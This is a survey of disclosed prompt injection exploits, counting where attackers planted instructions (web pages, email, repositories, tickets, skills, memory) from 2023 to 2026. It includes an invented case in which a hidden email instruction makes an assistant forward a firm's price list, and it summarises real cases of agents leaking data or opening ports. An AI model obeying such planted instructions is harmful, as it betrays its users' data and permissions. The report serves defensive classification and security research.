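# Where disclosed prompt injection exploits placed their instructions, 2023 to 2026

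## What an injection surface is and how exploits become public

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The attacker puts an instruction where the model will read it, and the model carries it out even though neither the developer nor the user wanted that. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it.

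The first cases were direct prompt injection, in which the attacker was also the user and typed the instruction straight into a chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker puts the instruction in content that the AI system will later read for the user, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and showed it working against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. A single poisoned page can reach everyone whose assistant opens it, so an attacker can reach more victims without extra work.

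The injection surface is the kind of content that holds the instruction. An attacker who types into the system has no surface to choose, so a count of exploits by surface is in practice a count of indirect injections.

### Why a model can follow text it should only read

An email assistant gives its model at least three inputs: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the messages the assistant has fetched. The model receives these as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The problem starts when the service joins the outside text to the user's prompt and passes the combined text to the model, a step Microsoft (2025) describes in explaining its own defences.

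Developers wrap each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user, the model's own earlier reasoning or a tool. The tags also imply that system text outranks user text, and that tool output should inform the answer but not be treated as instructions. But the model learns to respect these tags through training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues against comparing the two attacks. A developer can send a database its command and its data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, whatever it contains. According to David C, a language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. A line of hidden text in a CV may therefore determine how a recruiter's system scores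 it. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix this vulnerability completely, and advises developers to limit what a misled model can do.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for the boundary between roles inside models and did not find it. For *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role it assigns to each token. The training data was identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening and found that the assigned role depended on the style of the text, while the tags had almost no effect. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. When the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, the passages still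 scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

That result comes from one conversation and one fairly small model, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from an engineering perspective, that delimiters and role labels are good practice but not a hard security boundary.

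A published exploit is evidence that someone found a wording and a setting that worked on one product at one time, but it is poor evidence of how often the next attempt would succeed. When Ye and colleagues hid ordinary injections in a web page that an agent had to summarise, most of the models they tested followed them in 0 to 2% of trials, and the weakest model did so in 26%.

A filter also cannot remove every sentence that gives an order, because whether an order is legitimate can depend on what the user requested. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. That instruction is part of the material to summarise if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user told the agent to carry out the steps in the document.

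### From planted text to harm: an invented example

An office manager at a furniture maker uses an AI assistant that can read mail, search the firm's files and send messages. A timber supplier emails new delivery dates. The email also contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that processes the email to find the firm's current price list and forward it to an outside address. The supplier may be dishonest, or someone may have taken over its mailbox. The assistant cannot tell which, and the steps of the attack are the same either way.

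The email has no effect until the next morning, when the manager asks for a summary of the unread mail. The assistant fetches fourteen messages, including the one with the hidden sentence. The model then produces a request to search the files, followed by a request to forward what it found, and the software around it executes both with the manager's own permissions. The manager's screen shows a summary with the correct delivery dates.

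| Step | What happens | Part of the exploit chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier's email arrives with a hidden instruction | Injection surface: email |
| 2 | The manager asks for a summary and the assistant reads the inbox | Entry of the text into the model's input |
| 3 | The assistant finds the price list and forwards it | Action |
| 4 | An outsider has the firm's prices | Harm |

The surface is where the attacker's text enters, regardless of how the data leaves. In the example, email is both the way in and the way out, but the attacker could have used another exit. Microsoft describes several: an image whose web address contains the stolen data, which the user's browser sends out when it tries to load the image; a link that the user has to click; and a tool that writes to a public code repository. If step 3 had used any of these, the surface would still be email. If the manager had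 instead asked for a summary of a web page containing the same instruction, the surface would be the web page, even if the price list still left by email.

An exploit's name can suggest the wrong injection surface. Microsoft refers to one flaw it dealt with, which the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported, as a "data exfiltration via markdown image injection vulnerability". The image in that name is how the data leaves, not where the attacker placed the instructions, so the name alone is no reason to classify the case under images.

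Vendors can also fix an exploit somewhere other than its injection surface. Microsoft responded to Rehberger's report by blocking the route by which data left the system, on the principle that some injections will always get through and the system should prevent them from causing harm. Similarly, Copilot in Outlook can draft a message, but the user has to press send. Such a rule would have stopped the furniture maker's assistant at step 3, after the injection had succeeded. Outsiders may therefore still be able to place instructions on the same surface after a vendor announces a fix.

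Real chains can be longer. Brodt and colleagues divide them into seven stages. The first, initial access, ends once the attacker's text is in the model's input. The later stages are getting around the model's safety training, exploring what it can reach, planting something that lasts, taking further orders from the attacker, spreading to other users or systems, and achieving the attacker's goal, though they note that attackers skip and merge stages. They give two different counts of how many of the 36 studies and incidents they examined passed through four or more stages: at least 21 in the abstract and at least 15 in the introduction. The injection surface belongs only to the first stage, however many follow.

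### Where text can enter

A chatbot without tools reads only what its user types, while an agent, meaning an AI model that can use tools, also reads what its tools return. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as loading a web page, opening a mailbox or executing code. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent receives its prompts, the model writes a tool call, the software executes it, and the result is added to the text that holds the prompts. The model reads that text in the next round, so each round can bring in words that neither the developer nor the user wrote.

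In retrieval, a system searches a collection of documents and copies relevant passages into the model's input before the model answers. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can therefore get text into that input. Wang and colleagues classify such collections as only partly trusted, and note that most research treats them as trusted.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard way to connect an AI system to outside tools and data. The two kinds of text that come through it are tool results and tool descriptions, which the model reads to decide when to call each tool. A skill is a packaged set of instructions and files that a user installs to teach an agent a task. Its text is supposed to direct the agent, so an extra instruction inside it is hard to spot. In one published case that Chang and colleagues classify, a researcher hid commands in invisible characters inside an otherwise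 legitimate skill about security practices.

Memory consists of notes that an assistant stores and reads again in later conversations. An instruction saved to memory remains after the assistant has finished with the email or document it came from, and may reappear weeks later looking like one of the user's preferences. Many current models also read images and audio, so a picture or recording can carry an instruction just as text can.

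The attacker's task differs from place to place. Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, where the text sits on a website or in a code repository until a system retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to a chosen person, typically by email. They add a third route, in which the attacker tricks users into pasting the instruction in themselves. An attacker who wants one particular company's files has reason to prefer email, while one who will accept any victim can leave the text on a web page.

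### How an exploit becomes public

When things go smoothly, prompt injection exploits become public the same way most software flaws do. A researcher gets an attack to work and reports it privately to the vendor. The researcher keeps quiet while the vendor works on a fix, the two agree on a date, and one or both then publish. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists these steps as common elements of disclosure policies but doesn't require any of them.

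EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed the path closely. A single email from an outsider could extract internal data without the victim clicking anything. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the security firm Aim Labs had a working demonstration and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had a complete fix in place in May, and the advisory and the research appeared on June 11. A five-month lag between discovery and disclosure can put a case in a different quarter or year when exploits are counted by date.

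EchoLeak also received a CVE, a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, often the product's own vendor, assign these identifiers. The program defines a vulnerability as something that can be exploited to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its rules advise against applying the label to behaviour with no security impact. Microsoft makes the same distinction when it calls prompt injection "not necessarily a vulnerability" in itself. If hidden text makes an assistant write its summary in rhyme, the injection has worked, but probably nobody will issue a CVE. The CVE Board, which governs the program, has discussed a draft guide to when flaws of this kind should get one.

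Some vendors pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for reports that fall within their rules. An exploit counts as disclosed, with or without a CVE or a bounty, if a public report, paper or advisory describes a working attack on a named product or system.

Disclosure can also fail at the first step. For *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 (36%) offered no channel for reporting a flaw. A researcher who finds an exploit in one of those vendors' products has to look for a contact, publish without a fix, or drop the matter. If they drop it, the exploit never becomes public.

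### Disclosed exploits and attacks in use

A disclosed exploit proves that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has suffered it. An attack is in use when the injection was placed by someone other than a researcher testing or demonstrating a flaw. Security reports tend to blur this distinction. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production system, yet they also record that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using it outside research. The attackers in the published account were Aim Labs' own researchers.

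Microsoft has found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button sends the assistant a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted better placement in the assistant's answers and weren't trying to demonstrate a flaw.

The two kinds of record differ enough to affect official rankings. In August 2026 OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, again ranked prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models, based on practitioners' judgement. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reported that it would not have made the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the low counts to security teams fighting injection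 hard, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the counts would also be low if attackers had found easier ways in, or if victims never learned that a line of white text in an email was the cause.

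## Choosing the records and assigning each exploit to a surface

Anyone counting exploits by injection surface has to decide what to treat as one exploit, which list to take the exploits from, and how to classify those that fit two surfaces or none. Few of these choices are obviously right and most can change the totals, so a published count should state them.

### Reports, products and flaws

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a security report on AI products almost every day on his blog, Embrace the Red, in a series called "The Month of AI Bugs". The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which cover 15 named products. Four cover the coding editor Windsurf, and the coding agents Amp, Devin, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer are covered in three each. The other two posts cover deep research agents in general and AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads between coding agents.

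| Unit | Total for the series |
|---|---|
| Report | 29 posts |
| Report, without the post on a path-checking bug | 28 posts |
| Product | 15 products, plus 2 posts on no single product |
| Flaw | No agreed total |

*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes a path-checking bug in an MCP server that Anthropic wrote to give AI systems access to files. The server checked only how a directory path began. That is an ordinary programming error, so the post belongs in the count only if it also shows a prompt injection that exploits the error.

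Flaws are the hardest to count. According to Willison's summaries, the first Devin post reported that the agent had no protection against injected commands, and the next two showed that, as a result, Devin could leak secrets by several routes and open a port to the internet. That could be one flaw with several consequences, or a separate flaw for each route. The series also has posts on invisible instructions in Jules, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf. Willison traces the Jules case to Gemini, the model Jules runs on. If the flaw belongs to the model, every product built on it may share the flaw, including untested ones.

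In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. The collection is useful for studying how attackers word an injection, but counting its entries would give a misleading count by surface. One of its sources is LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, for which Chang and colleagues report 208,095 distinct samples. Email would easily rank first because the contest organisers chose it. Damianakis and Psounis also report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second contest achieved their objective.

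The report is the best of the four units, provided that a report means one working attack and all accounts of the same attack share a row. EchoLeak gets one row even though Aim Labs, Microsoft, and Reddy and Gujral all wrote about it. Anyone can open a report and check it, whereas counting flaws requires knowledge of a product's internals that outsiders seldom have. Counting products would leave out surfaces, because a product attacked through two surfaces would still get only one row. EchoLeak entered Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email, and Chang and colleagues describe another attack on Copilot that entered through a document about Albert Einstein.

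Counting reports favours prolific researchers. Willison notes that Rehberger made OpenHands run malware with the same attack he had used against Claude Computer Use in October 2024, and that attack would get a row each time. A count should therefore give a second total that includes each pairing of product and surface only once. If the two totals rank the surfaces differently, the ranking depends on which researchers published the most that year.

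Each row also needs a date, and the date of the first public report is the easiest to verify. AgentHopper was the last entry in the August 2025 series, but Brodt and colleagues list it under December, when Rehberger presented it at a conference. Their date moves it from the third quarter to the fourth. They list ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, under July 2025 but cite a report from September, and both dates fall in the third quarter.

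### Three lists and how cases got into them

| List | Who chose the cases | Scope | Information on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodt and colleagues | Four researchers | 36 incidents and studies, February 2023 to January 2026 | A short entry for each case |
| OWASP's tracker of agentic exploits and incidents | Volunteers and the project's maintainers | Agents, including failures with no attacker | Sometimes in the summary |
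| The Month of AI Bugs | One researcher | Mostly coding agents, August 2025 | In the individual posts |

Brodt and colleagues describe their cases as prominent, so the selection depends on their judgement of what mattered. Their table has an "Initial Access" column with entries such as "Received email" and "Jira ticket", which makes theirs by far the easiest of the three lists to code. However, the table draws heavily on a few people's work. Twelve of the 36 rows cite Rehberger, and three more cite work by Ben Nassi, one of the paper's authors.

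Some of their rows don't belong in a count of indirect injections. Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet as a public game, and the winner typed the winning message to it directly. Other rows don't qualify as disclosed exploits because their target is a type of system, such as "Email assistants" for the Morris II worm, rather than a named product or system.

OWASP's tracker adds an entry when someone proposes it and a maintainer accepts it. In May 2026 a contributor proposed Freysa and two other cases involving cryptocurrency agents, and noted that the tracker had none of that type. The proposal, ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, quotes the tracker's three rules for entries. An entry must refer to other vendors' work without repeating it, analyse the threat specific to agents and not merely label the case a prompt injection, and concern agents, not simple chatbots. A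 well-documented exploit could therefore be missing because it targeted a plain chatbot, and an exploit against an agent could be missing because nobody had submitted it. The same contributor had six candidates and held back three until better primary sources turned up.

The tracker classifies entries by threat, with labels such as "Agent Goal Hijack", and has no column for the surface. It also covers events that involved no injection, such as a Replit coding agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025. Anyone counting injection exploits has to remove these events first.

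Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) describes the series as focused on coding agents. These agents routinely read code, issues and web pages but probably few calendar invitations, so a surface that is rare in the series may be rare only in the products Rehberger tested. Most of the post titles name the result, such as leaked secrets or remote code execution, so whoever assigns the surfaces has to open each post to find out where the instruction was.

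The lists overlap, sometimes with the same exploit under different names. The exploit in the post "The AI Kill Chain in Action" appears as "Devin expose_port" in the table by Brodt and colleagues. At least three other posts from the series are in that table too, so adding the lists together would count these exploits twice. It makes sense to start with that table, because it records how each attack got in, and then check the other two lists for exploits it missed.

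*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a much larger public dataset with 7,725 entries at its release, is less suitable for this purpose than the smaller lists. According to its documentation, scripts use 56 keywords to collect CVEs and also scrape existing incident databases. The dataset also has an entry for every probe in garak and every attack plugin in promptfoo, two tools for testing models, and a test is not an exploit against a named product. The record format has a field for the attack vector, with values such as "prompt-injection" and "supply-chain", but the documentation shows no field for the surface. The scripts also merge entries that share a web reference, which could turn several exploits from one page into a single entry. The dataset is still a good place to look for cases that the smaller lists missed.

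Counting only CVEs would miss the many exploits that never get one. ppcvote lists no CVE for any of the three cryptocurrency cases. Only two of the 29 titles in the Month of AI Bugs include a CVE, and Willison's summaries of the first 15 posts add one more, for the coding editor Cursor. That CVE concerns diagrams that could load images from outside addresses. The diagrams were how data left Cursor, so identifying where the instructions were placed may require the original report even when an exploit has a CVE.

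### Rules for assigning a surface

The basic rule is to code each exploit by the first content that holds the attacker's instruction, regardless of the tool that fetched it. In an attack on GitHub's MCP server described by Chang and colleagues, the attacker writes an issue in a public code repository. The user asks an agent to deal with the issue, and the agent then copies information from private repositories into a public pull request. The agent reads the issue through MCP, but the attacker wrote only the issue, so the surface is repository content. In the attack that Brodt and colleagues call "MCP History Theft", the attacker runs the MCP server and controls the text it supplies, so that case belongs with tool descriptions.

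When an attack chains several locations together, only the first counts as the surface. In an attack on ChatGPT known as ZombAI, a web page planted an instruction in the assistant's memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new instructions from GitHub issues. The attacker had text in all three places, but the surface is the web page because the attack could not have started without it.

An exploit's surface can't be inferred from the product it targets. AgentFlayer targets Cursor, a coding tool, through a ticket in Jira, which companies use to track work. IdentityMesh targets Perplexity's Comet, a web browser, through a GitHub issue. Brodt and colleagues count targets when they report that coding assistants account for seven of their 21 cases from 2025 and 2026, so treating all seven as repository attacks would misclassify AgentFlayer.

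Classifying these two exploits also requires a convention for requests that developers write to each other. A GitHub issue counts as repository content because it is stored with the code, while a Jira ticket counts as workplace content. Someone could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, since an agent may treat issues and tickets similarly.

#### Exploits that work from several surfaces

Brodt and colleagues give "Code/issue/webpage" as the entry point for the GitHub Copilot exploit that ended in remote code execution. Choosing one of the three would be arbitrary, and counting all three would count one exploit three times. Multi-surface exploits therefore get their own code, with the surfaces listed beside it. To qualify, the exploit's report must name the surfaces that work, not just remark that other content might work too.

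GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, could enter through a document, a calendar invitation or an email. It is a multi-surface exploit in a detailed count, but all three surfaces are workplace content, so a count by broad group can assign it to that group without guessing.

An attack with several pieces can still have only one surface. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Devin in which one web page contains instructions for the agent to serve its files on a local web server and go to a second page. The second page contains instructions to open that server to the internet. The attacker needs both pages, but the only surface is web pages. An exploit is multi-surface when instructions on any one of several surfaces would be enough.

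#### Memory and images

Memory counts as a surface only when the attacker writes to it directly. The Einstein document used to attack Copilot made it save a malicious instruction to memory after the user answered a harmless question about the summary, and the instruction then affected later conversations. The surface in this case is still the document. Coding such cases as memory would hide where the attacker got in, which a defender would want to know.

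The surface is less clear for ElizaOS, a framework for building agents. Researchers at Princeton and the Sentient Foundation showed that an attacker on one platform could plant an instruction in memory that an agent shares across platforms such as Discord and X. A legitimate user's request on another platform later triggered the instruction. The surface is chat if the attacker only sends a message that the agent stores, and memory if the attacker can edit the stored records.

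An image counts as a surface only if the instruction is in its pixels. The October 2023 attack on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read pictures, qualifies because the image contained hidden text. ArtPrompt spells words out in typed characters, so it does not count as an image attack here, although Brodt and colleagues class it as multimodal.

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots, so they receive even the text of a web page as pixels. An attack on such an agent through a web page should still be coded as "web page", because the attacker wrote the page and the agent's own software took the screenshot.

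Not everyone would treat images as a surface. Brodt and colleagues regard multimodal injection as a separate category rather than another attack vector, and Damianakis and Psounis classify a readable instruction in a picture by its words. Their objection is reasonable because a picture can arrive by email or on a web page, and the code "image" doesn't record which. Adding a second column for how the picture arrived solves most of this problem.

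#### Links that write the user's prompt

Reprompt used a link whose address contained a prompt for Microsoft Copilot, so the attacker's words entered where the user's words normally go. Damianakis and Psounis define direct injection as text in the user's message and indirect injection as text in the data the system reads. Reprompt would be direct by that definition. But they also describe the direct attacker as the user, and the attacker behind Reprompt was an outsider. These two criteria conflict here because Damianakis and Psounis assume that only the user can write the user's message.

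To classify an injection as direct or indirect, it is better to ask who wrote the text and who it harms than which input field it arrived in. In Reprompt, the victim clicked a link and didn't write the prompt, so the exploit counts as indirect, with the link as its surface. The same reasoning covers the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. However, the assistant didn't read any content on the user's behalf in these cases, so a strict reading of the usual definition could exclude all such links. A count should show its total with and without them.

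#### A skill in a Word file

Brodt and colleagues give the entry point for an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork as "Skill file (.docx)", which could be classified as a document by its format or a skill by its function. Function is the better basis because an agent is supposed to follow a skill but only to read most documents, so an attacker using a skill has less work to do. The format could also easily have been different, since the attacker in the invisible-character case from the previous section used a plain text file.

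The choice moves a row from workplace content to developer content. It also makes a similar case harder to classify. Chang and colleagues describe a user asking Claude to carry out the setup steps in a PDF, which include a disguised command. As with a skill, the user wanted Claude to follow the file. It still counts as a document because nobody had packaged it as a skill or installed it for repeated use, but the difference is one of degree.

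### Carrier, delivery and trust

Two recent classification schemes have fields that look like the injection surface but measure something else. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, divides an attack into seven components:

- the carrier, the harmless-looking content around the instruction
- the delivery vector, which is either direct or indirect
- concealment, such as white text on a white background
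- the context-break, which makes the model treat what follows as a new instruction
- privilege escalation, which overcomes the model's refusals or misuses permissions it already has
- the payload, which is what the attacker wants done
- the return channel, through which results reach the attacker.

The delivery vector has an additional field, the channel, which records the medium through which the text arrived. If an applicant emails a CV containing a hidden instruction to a recruiter who uses an AI assistant, the CV is the carrier, the delivery is indirect and the channel is email. The surface is a document because the instruction is in the CV rather than the email.

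Here the carrier identifies the surface, but it doesn't always. McHugh's example of a carrier is a bug report, which could be a GitHub issue, a Jira ticket or an email, and a coder needs the channel to tell them apart. The channel alone isn't enough either, because McHugh's list of channels mixes kinds of content, such as email, with ways of fetching it, such as retrieval and tool output. The channel for EchoLeak is "email+RAG", but only the email matters for a count by surface, because RAG is the retrieval system that found the message.

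For a coder, the most useful part of the model is that McHugh records persistence separately from delivery. SpAIware, another attack on ChatGPT's memory, is carried by a website or an untrusted document and persists in memory. This separation agrees with the rule for memory above and lets a coder record both facts.

Chang and colleagues use a field called the source label to record whether the system's own policy treats a source as trusted. The label is separate from the surface because the same kind of content can have either label. For example, a company might trust email from its own staff but not email from outside. If a dishonest employee and a stranger both email the assistant the same hidden instruction, the surface is the same but the label differs. Defences that restrict what untrusted text can cause might stop the stranger's instruction but not the employee's.

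The label can also change during an attack. The Einstein document came from an untrusted source, but once Copilot had saved its instruction, that instruction could return in a later conversation as trusted guidance. The document was still the exploit's surface after the label changed.

A coder can usually find the surface in the report of an exploit, but needs to know the system's policy to assign the trust label. Chang and colleagues marked the label as unknown for two of the nine benchmarks they examined because the benchmarks did not specify it. In their six case studies, five attacks came from untrusted sources and one, the skill with invisible characters, came from a trusted source. Trust can't replace the surface, but it is worth recording in its own column wherever a report gives enough detail.

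### Two coders and a table of doubtful rows

At least two people should code every report independently, working from the original rather than from someone else's table. For example, Brodt and colleagues' table gives the entry point of the Devin attack with two web pages only as "Untrusted content", so a coder using only that table would have no surface to record.

Each coder should also copy out the words that support each code, which makes disagreements much quicker to settle. Damianakis and Psounis require the same of the language model that labels their attack texts. Rules alone won't prevent disagreements. McHugh supplies detailed labelling rules and still expects analysts to differ over where one of an attacker's objectives ends and the next begins.

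The share of matching codes exaggerates how well the coders agree, because some matches happen by chance, especially when one surface is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. As a hypothetical example, if two coders agree on 32 of 40 reports and would agree on 30% by chance, pₒ is 0.80, pₑ is 0.30, and κ is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. The coders should calculate κ before they discuss their differences, since discussion will remove most of them.

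Rows that remain doubtful after the discussion should appear in a published table, with the code they received and the best alternative. A reader who disagrees can then recalculate the totals. With the rules above, such a table might begin like this:

| Exploit | Code | Best alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Link | Direct injection | Drops out of the count |
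| Claude Cowork | Skill | Document | Moves to workplace content |
| CurXecute, an attack on Cursor through Slack or GitHub messages | Multi-surface | Chat, if only the Slack route works | Moves to workplace content |
| Morris II | Email | None, as the target is a type of assistant | Drops out of the count |
| AIXBT, a trading agent whose attacker broke into its control panel and queued two prompts | None, as the agent read no outside content | Other | Adds a row |

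## The count by surface and how it changed

In the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected, dated February 2023 to January 2026, web pages held the attacker's instruction more often than any other single surface. As a group, web pages and links account for as many cases as email, tickets, documents and other workplace content. Among the cases from 2025 onwards, developer content accounts for slightly more than either group. The growth of developer content appears under every reasonable way of counting these cases, but most of the rankings depend on the method used.

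### The 36 cases by surface

The surface codes below are this report's own, assigned by applying the previous section's rules to the "Initial Access" column. Brodt and colleagues wrote that column to describe each case and did not classify the entries by surface.

| Surface | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 8 | Bing Chat (two attacks), ChatGPT SpAIware, ChatGPT ZombAI, ChatGPT Search, Claude Computer Use (2024 and 2025), Devin remote code execution |
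| Repository content | 5 | CamoLeak, Copilot Backdoor, IdentityMesh, Windsurf SpAIware, AgentHopper |
| Email | 3 | Morris II, Microsoft 365 Copilot (August 2024), EchoLeak |
| Ticket or form | 2 | AgentFlayer, ForcedLeak |
| Link | 2 | HashJack, Reprompt |
| Document | 1 | Notion AI |
| Chat | 1 | Slack AI |
| Calendar | 1 | Invitation Is All You Need |
| Tool description | 1 | MCP History Theft |
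| Skill | 1 | Claude Cowork |
| Image | 1 | GPT-4V |
| Multi-surface | 5 | Prompt Infection, CurXecute, GitHub Copilot remote code execution, GeminiJack, ZombieAgent |
| Unspecified | 1 | Devin port exposure |
| Direct injection | 4 | ArtPrompt, APwT, DeepSeek, Freysa |

Without the four direct injections, 32 cases remain. Web pages account for 8 of them, or a quarter, and repository content is second with 5. If each multi-surface exploit is counted once for each of its surfaces, web pages rise to 10, repository content to 7 and email to 6, so the order at the top stays the same.

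Most entries in the column correspond directly to a code, but a few could be misread. ForcedLeak's entry point is a "Web-to-Lead form", a form on a company's public website that feeds its sales database. The agent reads the stored submission and never visits the website, so the case belongs with forms. HashJack hides its instruction in the part of a web address that follows a # sign. The surface is the link, because the page itself can be harmless.

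The unspecified case is the attack that made Devin open a port to the internet. Classifying it by Chang and colleagues' account would raise the web page count to nine, but the table leaves it unspecified so that every code comes from the same column.

The count for memory is zero because of the coding rules. Brodt and colleagues mark six cases in which the planted instruction returns in later sessions whatever the user asks about, but in all six it first arrived through another surface. Those six cases are a better guide than the zero count to how often attackers use memory.

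### How grouping changes the leader

Eleven surfaces are a lot for 32 cases, and six of them have one case each. Combining them into web pages with links, workplace content and developer content gives larger numbers, but no group then has the clear lead that one surface has in the full list.

Web pages and links account for 12 exploits, with 10 single-surface cases and two multi-surface ones that also work from a web page (Prompt Infection and the GitHub Copilot attack). Workplace content also accounts for 12, with eight single-surface cases and four multi-surface ones (Prompt Infection, CurXecute, GeminiJack and ZombieAgent). Developer content accounts for nine, with seven single-surface cases plus CurXecute and the GitHub Copilot attack. Together with one image case and one unspecified case, these totals add up to 35 rather than 32 because three exploits are each counted in two groups.

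The tie depends on how one treats links, multi-surface exploits and repeated attacks on the same product:

| Way of counting | Web pages and links | Workplace content | Developer content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-surface exploits count in each group they name | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| Same, without links | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Same, without cases whose listed target is a type of system | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Same, with each product once per group | 9 | 10 | 7 |
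| Single-surface exploits only | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The last row favours web pages because workplace assistants tend to search several kinds of content at once. It leaves out GeminiJack and ZombieAgent, which can start from an email or a file. That makes little sense in a count by group, since all their surfaces are workplace content. With both included, workplace content and web pages tie at 10.

Counting each product once per surface matters more for the single surfaces. Web pages fall from eight to five because Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude Computer Use each appear there twice. Repository content falls from five to four because GitHub Copilot appears twice. If ChatGPT Search is counted as part of ChatGPT, the two surfaces tie at four. Much of web pages' lead among single surfaces therefore comes from researchers returning to a few well-known products.

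Reclassifying or dropping a single doubtful case can break the 12-12 tie in either direction. Classifying the Devin port attack as a web page puts web pages and links ahead, and so does dropping Morris II, whose target is a type of assistant. Dropping Reprompt, or classifying Claude Cowork's skill file as a document, puts workplace content ahead. Anyone who cites this table to claim that "most prompt injection comes through email and documents" or "most comes through the web" is relying on one or two classification decisions.

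Developer content doesn't lead in any row of the table above. However, all of its cases are recent.

### Before and after the start of 2025

The same basis, with multi-surface exploits counted in each group they name, gives the following split:

| Period | Indirect cases | Web pages and links | Workplace content | Developer content | Image | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
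| 2024 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To the end of 2024** | **11** | **7** | **4** | **0** | **1** | **0** |
| 2025 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2025 to January 2026** | **21** | **5** | **8** | **9** | **0** | **1** |

Almost all of the change in the mix is a shift from the web to developer content. Web pages and links appear in 7 of the 11 earlier cases (64%) and 5 of the 21 later ones (24%), while developer content rises from none to 9 of 21 (43%). Workplace content doubles in number, but its share barely changes, from 36% to 38%.

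Web and link exploits were slightly more frequent per month in the second period, which lasted 13 months, than in the first, which lasted 23. Their share fell because exploits through other surfaces grew faster. Rehberger attacked Claude Computer Use through a web page in October 2024, and it was attacked the same way in a December 2025 case.

Like the overall tie, the order in the later period depends on how cases are classified and counted. Developer content leads workplace content by nine to eight, but treating Claude Cowork's file as a document reverses the order. If each product counts once per group, both have seven. Under every choice discussed here, though, developer content rises from no cases before 2025 to at least seven from 2025 onward.

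Eight of the 21 later cases date from August 2025, and four of those involve developer content. AgentHopper would be a fifth if dated by its first publication, so more than half of the developer cases became public that month. The other four date from April, June and July 2025 and January 2026. A chart of developer cases by month would therefore show a spike in August instead of steady growth.

### What the products could read and do

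An attacker can use a surface only if an AI product reads it, and surfaces appear in the table in roughly the order that these products gained access to them.

Most of the products in the earliest cases browsed the web. Six of the seven web cases before 2025 target Bing Chat, ChatGPT or Claude Computer Use, all of which could open web pages written by strangers. The one image case, from October 2023, targets an OpenAI model that had just become able to read images.

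Mail and company files came next. The first email case is Morris II in March 2024. Two workplace products, Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed in August. An attacker could reach Slack AI with a message in a public channel. Copilot searches the user's mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can send text, so an attack doesn't require the user to visit the attacker's website.

The first developer-content case is MCP History Theft, from April 2025. MCP dates only from November 2024, so there had been little time for an earlier case. Seven of the nine developer-content cases target coding tools, while none of the 15 cases before 2025 targets one, direct injections included. Coding agents routinely read source code, issues and tool descriptions, and much of this material comes from people the user has never met.

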